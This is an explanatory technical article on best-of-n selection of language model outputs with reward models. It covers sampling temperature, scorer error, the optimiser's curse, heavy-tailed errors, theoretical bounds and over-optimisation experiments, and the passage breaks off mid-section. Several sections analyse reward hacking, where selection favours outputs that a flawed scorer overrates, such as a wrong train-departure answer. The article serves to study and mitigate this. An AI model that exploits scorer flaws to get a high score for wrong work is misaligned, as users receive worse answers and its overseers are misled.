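# Choosing among sampled language model outputs with reward functions, and how well the chosen outputs generalise

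## How a language model's outputs are sampled, scored and chosen

A language model usually gives different answers when it receives the same question several times, and some are better than others. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n answers, score each one with a scoring function, and keep the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the model. Related methods score unfinished answers while the model is still writing them, or feed high-scoring programs back to the model to be improved. People use these methods to solve mathematics and programming problems, pick chat replies that users will prefer, attack open research problems and produce training data. All of these methods depend on the scoring function, which usually only approximates what users want, so a high score may not predict how well the chosen output works later.

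### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The software that runs the model picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a large language model as a conditional probability distribution over sequences of text, meaning that, given a prompt, every possible output has some probability.

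Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens this distribution. If the model computes the number z for a token, sampling at temperature τ picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z/τ). If two tokens have z values of 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. High temperatures produce more unusual continuations, but also more mistakes and nonsense.

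At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so every run should give the same text. Outputs from commercial services still vary. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load, and this changes the output. Users also cannot always set the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users report that the programming interface for those models returns an error when they specify a temperature.

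Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects the chance of a right answer. They tested four models on three benchmarks (programming, mathematics, and questions about what people believe about each other's beliefs), typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. Either the model was always right at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or it was always wrong at zero, however many samples were drawn, but improved up to some positive temperature and then declined.

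Too little randomness also wastes samples, because many of them come out nearly identical at low temperature (*CarBoN*, 2025). Studies disagree somewhat about whether to mix temperatures. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) found that models solve different problems at different temperatures, and that spreading the samples over several temperatures added 7.3 percentage points on average. Orly and colleagues also found that mixing beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but most of this benefit disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to the number of samples. A well-chosen single temperature is probably good enough for most purposes.

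Repeated sampling helps because each sample is another chance to get a right answer. If one sample is right with probability p, then n independent samples include at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99% chance in 100. Coverage is how much probability the model gives to good outputs, and so how likely n samples are to include one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measure it as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. They also consider precision, which is how often one can identify the right samples in the collection. They point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every text some probability has perfect coverage, which is useless without a way to identify the right text.

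### Scoring, and how it goes wrong

A scorer is any function that gives a candidate a number, called the proxy reward. It may be a set of unit tests for a program, a proof checker, a simulator, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human or machine judgements of earlier outputs. A scorer that judges whether an answer is correct is called a verifier. The true reward is how good the candidate is by the standard its users care about. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the correctness of a proof and the helpfulness of a chat reply as examples. Usually nobody can compute the true reward when choosing a candidate, so best-of-n uses the proxy reward instead. It draws n candidates independently, computes the proxy reward of each, and returns the candidate with the highest.

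In an invented example, a user asks when to leave for a train that departs at 14:10. The ride to the station takes 35 minutes and the user wants to arrive ten minutes early, so the right answer is 13:25. The model produces five answers, and a reward model biased towards long, orderly explanations scores them.

| Candidate | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: 13:25, with no explanation | 0.62 | 0.8 |
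| B: 13:25, with the subtraction written out | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| C: 13:35, leaving out the ten minutes | 0.41 | 0.0 |
| D: "around half past one" | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| E: 13:45, after a long, tidy explanation that adds the ten minutes instead of subtracting them | 0.93 | 0.0 |

The scorer ranks A, B, C and D correctly. Its only error is to give E the highest score, so best-of-five returns E, a time that makes the user miss the train.

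Drawing fewer answers would have given a higher true reward on average. Suppose the developer draws some of these five answers at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The average true reward is 0.40 with one answer, 0.48 with two, 0.38 with three, 0.20 with four and zero with all five. The average proxy reward rises with each added answer, from 0.65 to 0.93.

Candidate E is an example of reward hacking, because it gets a high proxy reward and a low true reward through a flaw in the scorer. Over-optimisation is selecting so hard on the proxy that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use "reward hacking" for the exploitation of weaknesses in a reward model, while Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025),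 in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define it as the fall in true reward that begins past a threshold while the proxy keeps rising. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from a bidder who has overestimated the item's worth. Reward hacking does not require intention. The model in the example wrote E without access to the scores, and a larger sample made it more likely that the candidates would include such an answer.

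Real reward models are biased towards length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

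### Origins

The summarisation study is also one of the origins of selection with a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary a person would prefer. For a post x with preferred summary y₁ and rejected summary y₀, training reduces −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where r is the model's score and σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. Their main method was reinforcement learning, but they used best-of-n to test scoring functions. They used each function to choose from more and more samples, and asked people to judge the chosen summaries. With ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, quality peaked at fewer samples than with the reward models, and at a lower level.

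In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, made selection the main method. They had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This raised accuracy considerably once the training set was large enough. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits them with the standard form of best-of-n with a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues cite an earlier system by Nichols and colleagues (2020), which ranked sampled story continuations by what human workers preferred.

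### Three families of procedure

Some procedures draw each candidate independently, so a developer can generate all the candidates at once without knowing anything about the structure of the problem. Best-of-n works this way, as do methods that change only how the final output is chosen. Self-consistency, for example, takes the most common answer and needs no scorer; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it alongside best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). A large λ makes this close to ordinary best-of-n, and a λ near zero makes it close to a uniformly random choice. Coverage limits all these methods. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* that the candidates all come from the same distribution, so if the best answers are very rare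 in it, drawing more samples helps only slowly.

A long solution can go wrong early, which wastes the rest of the sample. To reduce this waste, a search program keeps a tree of partial solutions. It samples several possible next steps from the model, scores the results and draws further samples from the promising branches. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. Monte Carlo tree search, which comes from game-playing programs, also returns to branches it has tried only a few times, and updates its estimate of each branch using the results of attempts that continued from it. Many of these methods use a process reward model, a learned scorer that rates each step and not only the final answer. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best where finished answers can be checked reliably, as in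 mathematics and programming.

Evolutionary search repeatedly asks the model to alter or combine earlier high-scoring candidates, scores the results and keeps some of them for the next round. Xu and colleagues use four operations on solutions: merging two of them, deleting a segment, transplanting a segment from one into another, and joining the beginning of one to the end of another. They argue that such splices can produce candidates the model would hardly ever write in a single run. They also caution that an improbable candidate is not necessarily correct, so the search relies heavily on the scorer to identify correct candidates. Evolutionary search overlaps with tree search. Wei and colleagues describe tree searches in which every node is a complete solution and every branch is a rewrite.

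### Selecting outputs and changing weights

None of these procedures changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so the model's distribution over outputs stays the same however many samples are drawn. A user who asks the same question without the scorer gets an ordinary sample.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the same kind of scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Training in the summarisation study aimed to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. Wei and colleagues distinguish this training signal, which has lasting effects across many problems, from the reward in search, which temporarily guides work on one problem.

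Best-of-n selection requires n samples for every new prompt, while a model trained with reinforcement learning can answer with one. If a flawed scorer leads to bad choices in best-of-n, a developer can correct the problem by replacing the scorer. After reinforcement learning, the flaw has already affected the model's weights, so replacing the scorer does not undo its effects. However, Wu and colleagues report that untuned base models, sampled at several temperatures, performed comparably to versions trained with reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning works partly by raising the probability of outputs the model could already produce, but does not establish it.

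### What selection yields, and what "generalises" means

Some selected outputs are used only once, as when a chat service draws 16 replies to each message and sends the best. In such cases the scorer has to generalise, because it must rank replies to prompts that its builders never saw. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by applying reward models trained on Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the human judges on 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as the judges agreed with each other (66.9%), and a smaller model agreed on 62.4%. That is a good result for ordinary pairs of summaries, but it is weaker evidence about best-of-n with a large n, which chooses from the few candidates with extreme scores. A scorer can be wrong about those candidates even if it is right about all the others, as in the train example.

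Other selected outputs are things people keep using, such as a program, a reward function for training a robot, or an agent scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent). Such an output generalises if it works on new cases. Selection can mislead even when the scorer is perfectly accurate on the cases it covers. Suppose a developer compares a thousand route-planning programs on twenty maps and keeps the one with the shortest routes. The measured lengths are correct, but the program may have won because of peculiarities of those twenty maps, and this becomes more likely as the developer compares more programs. Testing it on held-out maps, which played no part in the selection, can detect the problem, but it will not show how the program performs on a different kind of map, such as mountain roads if the program was selected on city streets. This difference between the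 cases used for selection and those met later is called a distribution shift.

Selected outputs can also become training data. In expert iteration, a developer fine-tunes a model on the best of its own sampled outputs, draws new samples from the fine-tuned model and repeats the process. This changes the model's weights, but in a separate step after the selection. The trained model's behaviour then has to generalise to other prompts and settings. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions that their search had found for one set of multi-step questions, MuSiQue, and tested them on further questions from that set and on a different set, Bamboogle. Cobbe and colleagues note that labelling solutions by their final answer lets through some that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. A model trained on such solutions may learn the faulty reasoning too.

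## What mathematics says about best-of-n selection

Selecting the highest-scoring of n samples changes the distribution of outputs, making high-scoring ones more common than in the model's own distribution. One can calculate how much the distribution changes, and how often the selected output scores higher than an ordinary sample, while knowing almost nothing about the model or the scorer. Estimating how much of a high score reflects real quality requires stronger assumptions.

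### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It is the sum over all outputs x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it is large if P often produces outputs that are rare under Q. If P always returns one output that Q produces 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Researchers use the divergence from the original model to estimate roughly how much of that model's ordinary behaviour remains.

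For best-of-n, this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The bound comes from replacing each candidate's score with its percentile, the share of the model's outputs that score lower. If ties are very rare, the percentile of a single sample is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a percentile below a given value u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this density, taken over the winners, is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 that is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

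The win rate of best-of-n is the chance that the selected output scores higher than one fresh sample from the model, counting a tie as half a win. If no scores tie, each of the n candidates and the fresh sample is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh sample therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). For n = 16 this is 16/17, or 94%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's likeliest output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long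 answers, which rarely repeat, but not for questions such as "What is the capital of France?". In the simplest case they consider, the model produces one of two outputs with equal probability. However large n is, best-of-n can then diverge from the model by at most log 2 (0.69 nats) and win at most 75% of the time, because a fresh sample ties with it half the time. Pass-or-fail scorers also limit the divergence. If 10% of a model's programs pass a test suite and the developer picks at random among those that pass, the divergence never exceeds log 10, or 2.3 nats.

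Best-of-n also comes close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares it with the optimal distribution, assuming continuous scores. The optimal distribution multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where u is the output's percentile and c is a constant. At 1.84 nats, it wins 94.13% of the time and best-of-16 wins 94.12%. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that uses computing power more efficiently than best-of-n but divergence less efficiently. It keeps sampling until an output reaches a preset score. At 1.84 nats, it wins 92% of the time but needs only about six samples on average. If it uses 16 samples on average, it wins 97% of the time, but its divergence rises to 2.77 nats.

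The gain in score grows slowly with n. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the reward gained from both best-of-n and reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. It also describes a later proof that the gain cannot grow faster than this.

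In all these results, winning means getting a higher proxy reward. The formulas describe how strongly best-of-n selects, and they apply equally to good and bad scorers. At n = 16, a scorer that computed a meaningless checksum from each text would also have a 94% win rate by its own scores, and would move the model's distribution by the same 1.84 nats.

### The optimiser's curse

The highest score is usually an overestimate, even if each candidate's score is right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, a counterpart to the winner's curse.

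Suppose the true rewards of a model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the best of 16 outputs has an average proxy reward of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. True reward and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of any high score, and the winner's expected true reward is about 1.25. That is higher than the 0 expected from an ordinary sample, but only half the improvement in proxy reward. With a perfect scorer, the winner's expected true reward would be 1.77.

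More generally, if the true reward and the proxy's error are normal and independent, the share of the proxy gain that is real is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, this share is one fifth, and best-of-16 gives a proxy gain of 3.95 and a true gain of 0.79. Drawing more samples increases both the overestimate and the true reward. With 1,000 samples and the original errors, the proxy gain is 4.58 and the true gain is 2.29. Independent normal errors therefore explain why the true reward of a selected output tends to fall short of its proxy score, but not why the true reward would fall as n rises.

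In the second example, the error comes from a small test. A developer generates 1,000 independent designs for a question-answering agent and scores each on the same 30 yes-or-no questions. Every design guesses at random, so its true accuracy is 50%. A single design has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of getting 24 or more questions right, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 51%. On average the winner gets 23.6 right, so it appears to be almost 80% accurate. On new questions it will get about half right, like all the others.

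A longer test inflates the winner's score less. The winner would score about 59% on 300 questions and about 53% on 3,000. Real designs also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead usually reflects higher accuracy. If true accuracies varied around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the winner on 30 questions would score well over 80% and have a true accuracy of about 58%. The calculation assumes that the designs succeed and fail independently. A thousand slight variations on one design would get mostly the same questions right, so there would be fewer independent chances for a lucky score.

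A held-out test shows that the design in the second example was lucky, but it doesn't catch the errors in the first, which come from the scorer. A reward model that overrates an answer will overrate it every time, so only a better scorer or a measurement of the true reward can reveal the mistake.

### Errors with heavy tails

Whether more selection keeps helping depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and varies the error's distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−tx) as x grows. Stock-market returns are a familiar example, whereas normal distributions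 have light tails.

If true rewards and the proxy's errors are both standard normal, a candidate with a proxy reward of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to combine a true reward of 5 with an error of 5 as a true reward of 0 with an error of 10. Under normal distributions, two fairly large values are much more likely than one very large value. If the errors instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first. The candidate's expected true reward is then about 0.4, compared with 5 under normal errors. With these heavy-tailed errors, a higher score makes it more certain that the scorer has made a huge mistake about an ordinary output, and at a proxy reward of 100 the expected true reward is about 0.04.

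Kwa and colleagues study a rule that accepts any output whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that, as the threshold rises, the expected true reward of the accepted outputs returns to that of an ordinary sample. This holds when the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a fairly regular heavy tail, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. Best-of-n behaves the same way, because a larger n raises the winner's likely score. A little selection may still help before the gain disappears. If the error is still independent but its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit.

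If the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no change in true reward, even at a small KL divergence. It can do this by very rarely producing outputs whose proxy reward is far too high, which barely changes its output distribution.

If the scorer's errors are independent of the true reward, the worst outcome in the limit is that the selected outputs are of ordinary quality. Selection can do worse than that only if the errors are related to the true reward, as when a scorer gives too high a score to a style of answer that tends to be wrong. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found that they seemed to have light tails, yet other researchers have measured over-optimisation with similar models. They think a relation between the errors and the true reward explains this. They also show that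 selection can fail even when the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. In their example, the scorer makes normally distributed errors about mediocre outputs and none about very good or very bad ones. Nearly all the extreme scores then go to mediocre outputs, and the true reward of the selected outputs stays bounded however high the threshold.

### Why a large n can make things worse

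Huang and colleagues drop the assumption that errors are independent of quality. They assume only that the proxy reward is accurate on average over the model's outputs, and ask what a selection rule can guarantee in the worst case. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the proxy and true rewards over these outputs, with both rewards between 0 and 1. They compare the selection rule with some better distribution over outputs, π*, and define the loss as the expected true reward under π* minus the expected true reward under the selection rule.

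The guarantee depends on coverage, which has two measures. Both use the ratio of an output's probability under π* to its probability under the model. Average coverage, C, is the mean of this ratio over outputs drawn from π*, and uniform coverage is its largest value over all outputs. Large values mean poor coverage. Suppose the ratio is 10 for 99% of the outputs drawn from π* and 1,000 for the other 1%. The average is about 20, but the maximum is 1,000. For language models, uniform coverage can be exponentially larger than average coverage, so it is much more realistic to assume that the average is small than that the maximum is.

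Leaving out constants, the loss from best-of-n is at most C log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε. A larger sample is more likely to contain a good output, so the first term falls as n grows, but it is also more likely to contain an output that the scorer badly overrates, so the second term rises. For example, a scorer might be perfect except for one kind of worthless output, which it gives the highest possible score and which the model produces once in 10,000 samples. Here ε is only 0.01, but best-of-n returns the worthless output 1% of the time when n is 100, 63% when n is 10,000, and 99% when n is 50,000.

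Choosing n well balances the two terms, but the loss still shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n gives best-of-n a better guarantee under average coverage. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a quarter of √C·ε. The difference matters for very accurate scorers. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed loss for best-of-n falls by a factor of roughly 100, while the theoretical lower limit falls by a factor of 1,000. Under uniform coverage, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n to the faster rate. The best n also varies from prompt to prompt, and a developer usually cannot know it.

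Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting β to control how strongly it trusts the scorer. It works as follows:

1. The program draws n outputs from the model and scores them.
2. It finds a cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these outputs equals 1. This quantity becomes the weight of an output. Outputs below the cut-off have a weight of zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.
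3. It draws a fresh batch of outputs and considers them one at a time. It accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any output could have.
4. It returns the first output it accepts. If it rejects the whole batch, it returns one further sample.

If the model gives each of the five answers to the train question from the previous section equal probability, the cut-off with β = 0.2 is 0.465. The program always rejects C and accepts D 7% of the time, A 29%, B 64% and E, which is wrong but overrated, 87%. It returns E 46.5% of the time and B 34.5%, and the expected true reward is 0.48, compared with 0.40 for a single random answer and almost zero for best-of-n with a large n. With β = 0.1, it accepts only B and E, and the expected true reward drops to 0.38.

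In effect, the method requires more evidence before making rare outputs common. Because the weights rise linearly with reward, no output can become more than about 1/β times as common as it was in the model. A penalty on KL divergence gives exponential weights, which can multiply probabilities far more. With the right β, the loss from InferenceTimePessimism matches the theoretical limit up to a constant, and for any fixed β the guarantee holds however large n becomes. But the right β is ε/√C, and ε and C are usually unknown. The method also needs somewhat more samples than well-tuned best-of-n.

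### A different verdict with win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n than the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, because they measure success, scorer error and coverage differently. The two sets of assumptions are as follows.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Expected true reward | Chance of beating an ordinary sample on true reward |
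| Scorer error | Average squared difference between proxy and true reward | How often the scorer ranks two ordinary samples wrongly |
| Coverage | Average ratio between the probabilities under π* and the model | How much of π* lies above M times the model's probability |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Not optimal, except under uniform coverage | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with too large an n | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

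Some researchers argue that because reward models learn mostly from comparisons, the numerical values of their scores are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, changes the squared error but not the ranking error or which candidate is chosen.

Expected reward and win rate lead to different conclusions about best-of-n mainly because of rare, extremely good outputs. Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on cases in which an unlikely group of outputs has a high true reward that is not reflected in the scorer's ratings. Missing these outputs greatly lowers expected reward but barely lowers win rate, because an output that is a hundred times as good as its rival still counts as a single win. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant, and well-tuned best-of-n is optimal in both analyses.

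Win rate is a sensible measure for chat replies, where users mostly notice which of two answers is better. Expected reward better describes the goal of someone searching for a faster algorithm, who cares a great deal about the size of the improvement. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small ranking error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward, so their result offers little reassurance in such a search. Over-optimisation is a problem under both measures. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from scorer errors grows in proportion to n times the ranking error, up to a logarithmic factor.

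### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues study how the true reward changes as selection becomes stronger. They express the true reward as a function of the proxy percentile u and average it over the density nuⁿ⁻¹. This formula also works for non-integer n, so they can differentiate it with respect to n. They prove that the resulting curve changes direction at most once.

This allows four shapes for the curve of true reward against the number of samples. If true reward always rises with the proxy percentile, more samples always help. If true reward rises over most of the range but falls near the top, the curve rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking. If true reward falls first and rises near the top, a little selection hurts but a lot helps, which they call "reward grokking". If true reward falls throughout, any selection hurts. When true reward starts to fall very early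 in the ranking, the curve can peak below one sample, so developers see only the decline.

As an example of reward hacking, let the true reward be u − u²⁰, where u is the output's percentile under the scorer, written as a fraction. The true reward rises to 0.81 near the 85th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20). This is 0.45 with one sample and 0.63 with four or five, but only 0.50 with 16 and 0.16 with 100. Best-of-100 is much worse than a single sample, even though the scorer ranks most outputs in the right order.

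Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the proxy score, 1 again in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.45 with one sample, 0.74 with five, 0.02 with 100 and almost 1 with 100,000, so the curve turns twice, which the theorem rules out. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. That plausibly describes many scorers, but it is an assumption. Hacking, which they call "inevitable", is certain to appear eventually if the true reward falls at the top of the proxy ranking, but it may not appear otherwise.

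If the curve has a single peak, a developer can look for it with HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues. HedgeTune takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles and solves for the n at which the curve's derivative is zero. The true rewards have to be measured, perhaps by human judges or by a better scorer that is too expensive for everyday use. The procedure also assumes that later prompts will resemble those used for calibration.

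### Softer selection rules

A developer who distrusts the highest scores can also use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a model's outputs. Sriraman and Block propose a rule of this form. The developer draws n samples, keeps the top n/M by proxy reward and returns one of those at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 16, this means choosing from the best 63. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 ordinary samples can then appear at most 16 times in 10,000 among the chosen outputs, however many samples the developer draws. Their bound on the loss in win rate contains no term that grows with n. However, the rule often passes over the best candidate when the scorer has identified it correctly, and the developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a larger n is not a concern.

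Soft best-of-n, which chooses with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward), gives every candidate some chance. In the train example with λ = 2, it returns E 32% of the time when choosing among all five answers, and the expected true reward is 0.42. As n grows with λ fixed, its output distribution approaches the one that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on KL divergence, which is also the objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Soft best-of-n sometimes returns answers that the scorer correctly rated as poor. It also has two settings to tune, n and λ, and if n is too small, there may be no value of λ that reaches the best attainable true reward.

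Khalaf and colleagues designed Best-of-Poisson to need only one setting, μ. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result is almost identical to the penalised optimum, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at the same expected proxy reward. Because μ can take any positive value, a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly, which is impossible in ordinary best-of-n because n must be a whole number. But the computation needed for each answer becomes unpredictable, and because the program still returns the highest-scoring candidate, it over-optimises at large μ just as best-of-n does.

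The selection rules are easiest to compare by the largest factor by which each can raise the probability of a single output. This factor also limits how much selection can amplify a rare flaw in the scorer. The table assumes proxy rewards between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Greatest increase in the probability of one output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n times | More samples also mean more exposure to scorer errors |
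| Random choice from the top 1/M | M times | Often passes over the best candidate |
| Soft best-of-n | n or e^λ times, whichever is smaller | Sometimes returns low-scoring candidates; two settings |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ + 1 times | Varying cost; over-optimises if μ is large |
| InferenceTimePessimism | About 1/β times | More samples; the best β depends on unknown quantities |

Limiting how much selection can raise an output's probability also limits its benefit. If good answers are 1,000 times rarer than a user would like, a rule that multiplies probabilities by at most 16 cannot supply them reliably.

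### What the proofs assume about the scorer

Most of these guarantees start from an average error over ordinary samples. A developer can estimate that average by collecting true rewards for a few hundred outputs, but that sample is too small to reliably detect flaws that appear once in 10,000 outputs. To be 95% confident that a flaw is rarer than that, the developer would need to check about 30,000 ordinary outputs without seeing it. Best-of-n with n = 10,000 would find a once-in-10,000 flaw more often than not. Judging the selected outputs directly takes less work, and researchers do this in experiments on over-optimisation, but it requires access to the true reward and only covers the prompts in the test.

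The shape of the tail is even harder to establish. A finite set of scores cannot rule out an enormous error on an output that nobody has drawn. Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with extreme scores and found none that would cause a catastrophe, but they point out that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They expect the assumption that errors are independent of quality to fail in practice. For example, a reward model biased towards long answers consistently overrates them, so selection favours them.

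The theorems of Huang and colleagues and of Sriraman and Block apply to a single prompt, and scorer error and coverage can differ from prompt to prompt. A value of n that is best on average may be too large for a prompt on which the scorer is poor. The theorems also take the scorer's accuracy as given and do not establish whether it will last. If users begin to ask different kinds of questions, or the developer replaces the model that generates the candidates, the old error estimate no longer applies.

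Finally, the proofs assume that each output has a definite true reward. This is reasonable when the output is itself a proof and the reward is its correctness. For chat replies, as Sriraman and Block observe, people usually provide only comparisons, and it is unclear whether these reflect any true numerical reward. People may also prefer different answers, in which case even the correct ranking depends on whom the developer asks.

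## Experiments that compare a learned reward with a known true reward

Whether the true reward falls at the values of n that people use depends on the mistakes real reward models make. Measuring this requires a true reward for thousands of selected outputs. Human judgements cost too much at that scale, so most experiments use a large reward model in place of people and treat its scores as the true reward.

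### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. It learns from pairs of answers, as in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, by reducing the loss −log σ(z), where z is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

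Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the predicted probability would be 0.31, the loss would be 1.17, and the gradient on the two scores would be more than twice as large. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it.

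The loss depends only on the answers in the training pairs, so the reward model's scores for other answers are extrapolations. If the longer answer was always the better one in training, the reward model may learn to reward length itself and give its highest scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on. Best-of-n with a large n tends to find such answers because it draws rare kinds of answer missing from the training pairs.

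### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that most later studies copy. They worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Their stand-in for people, the "gold" model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions. The experiment had four steps:

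1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept back a tenth for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They selected answers by proxy score, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results.

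They reused one large pool of answers for every value of n, calculating the average gold score of the winner over all possible subsets of size n. This gives a much smoother curve than repeated random draws.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The gold score first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula R = d(α − βd), where R is the gain in gold score over an ordinary sample and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

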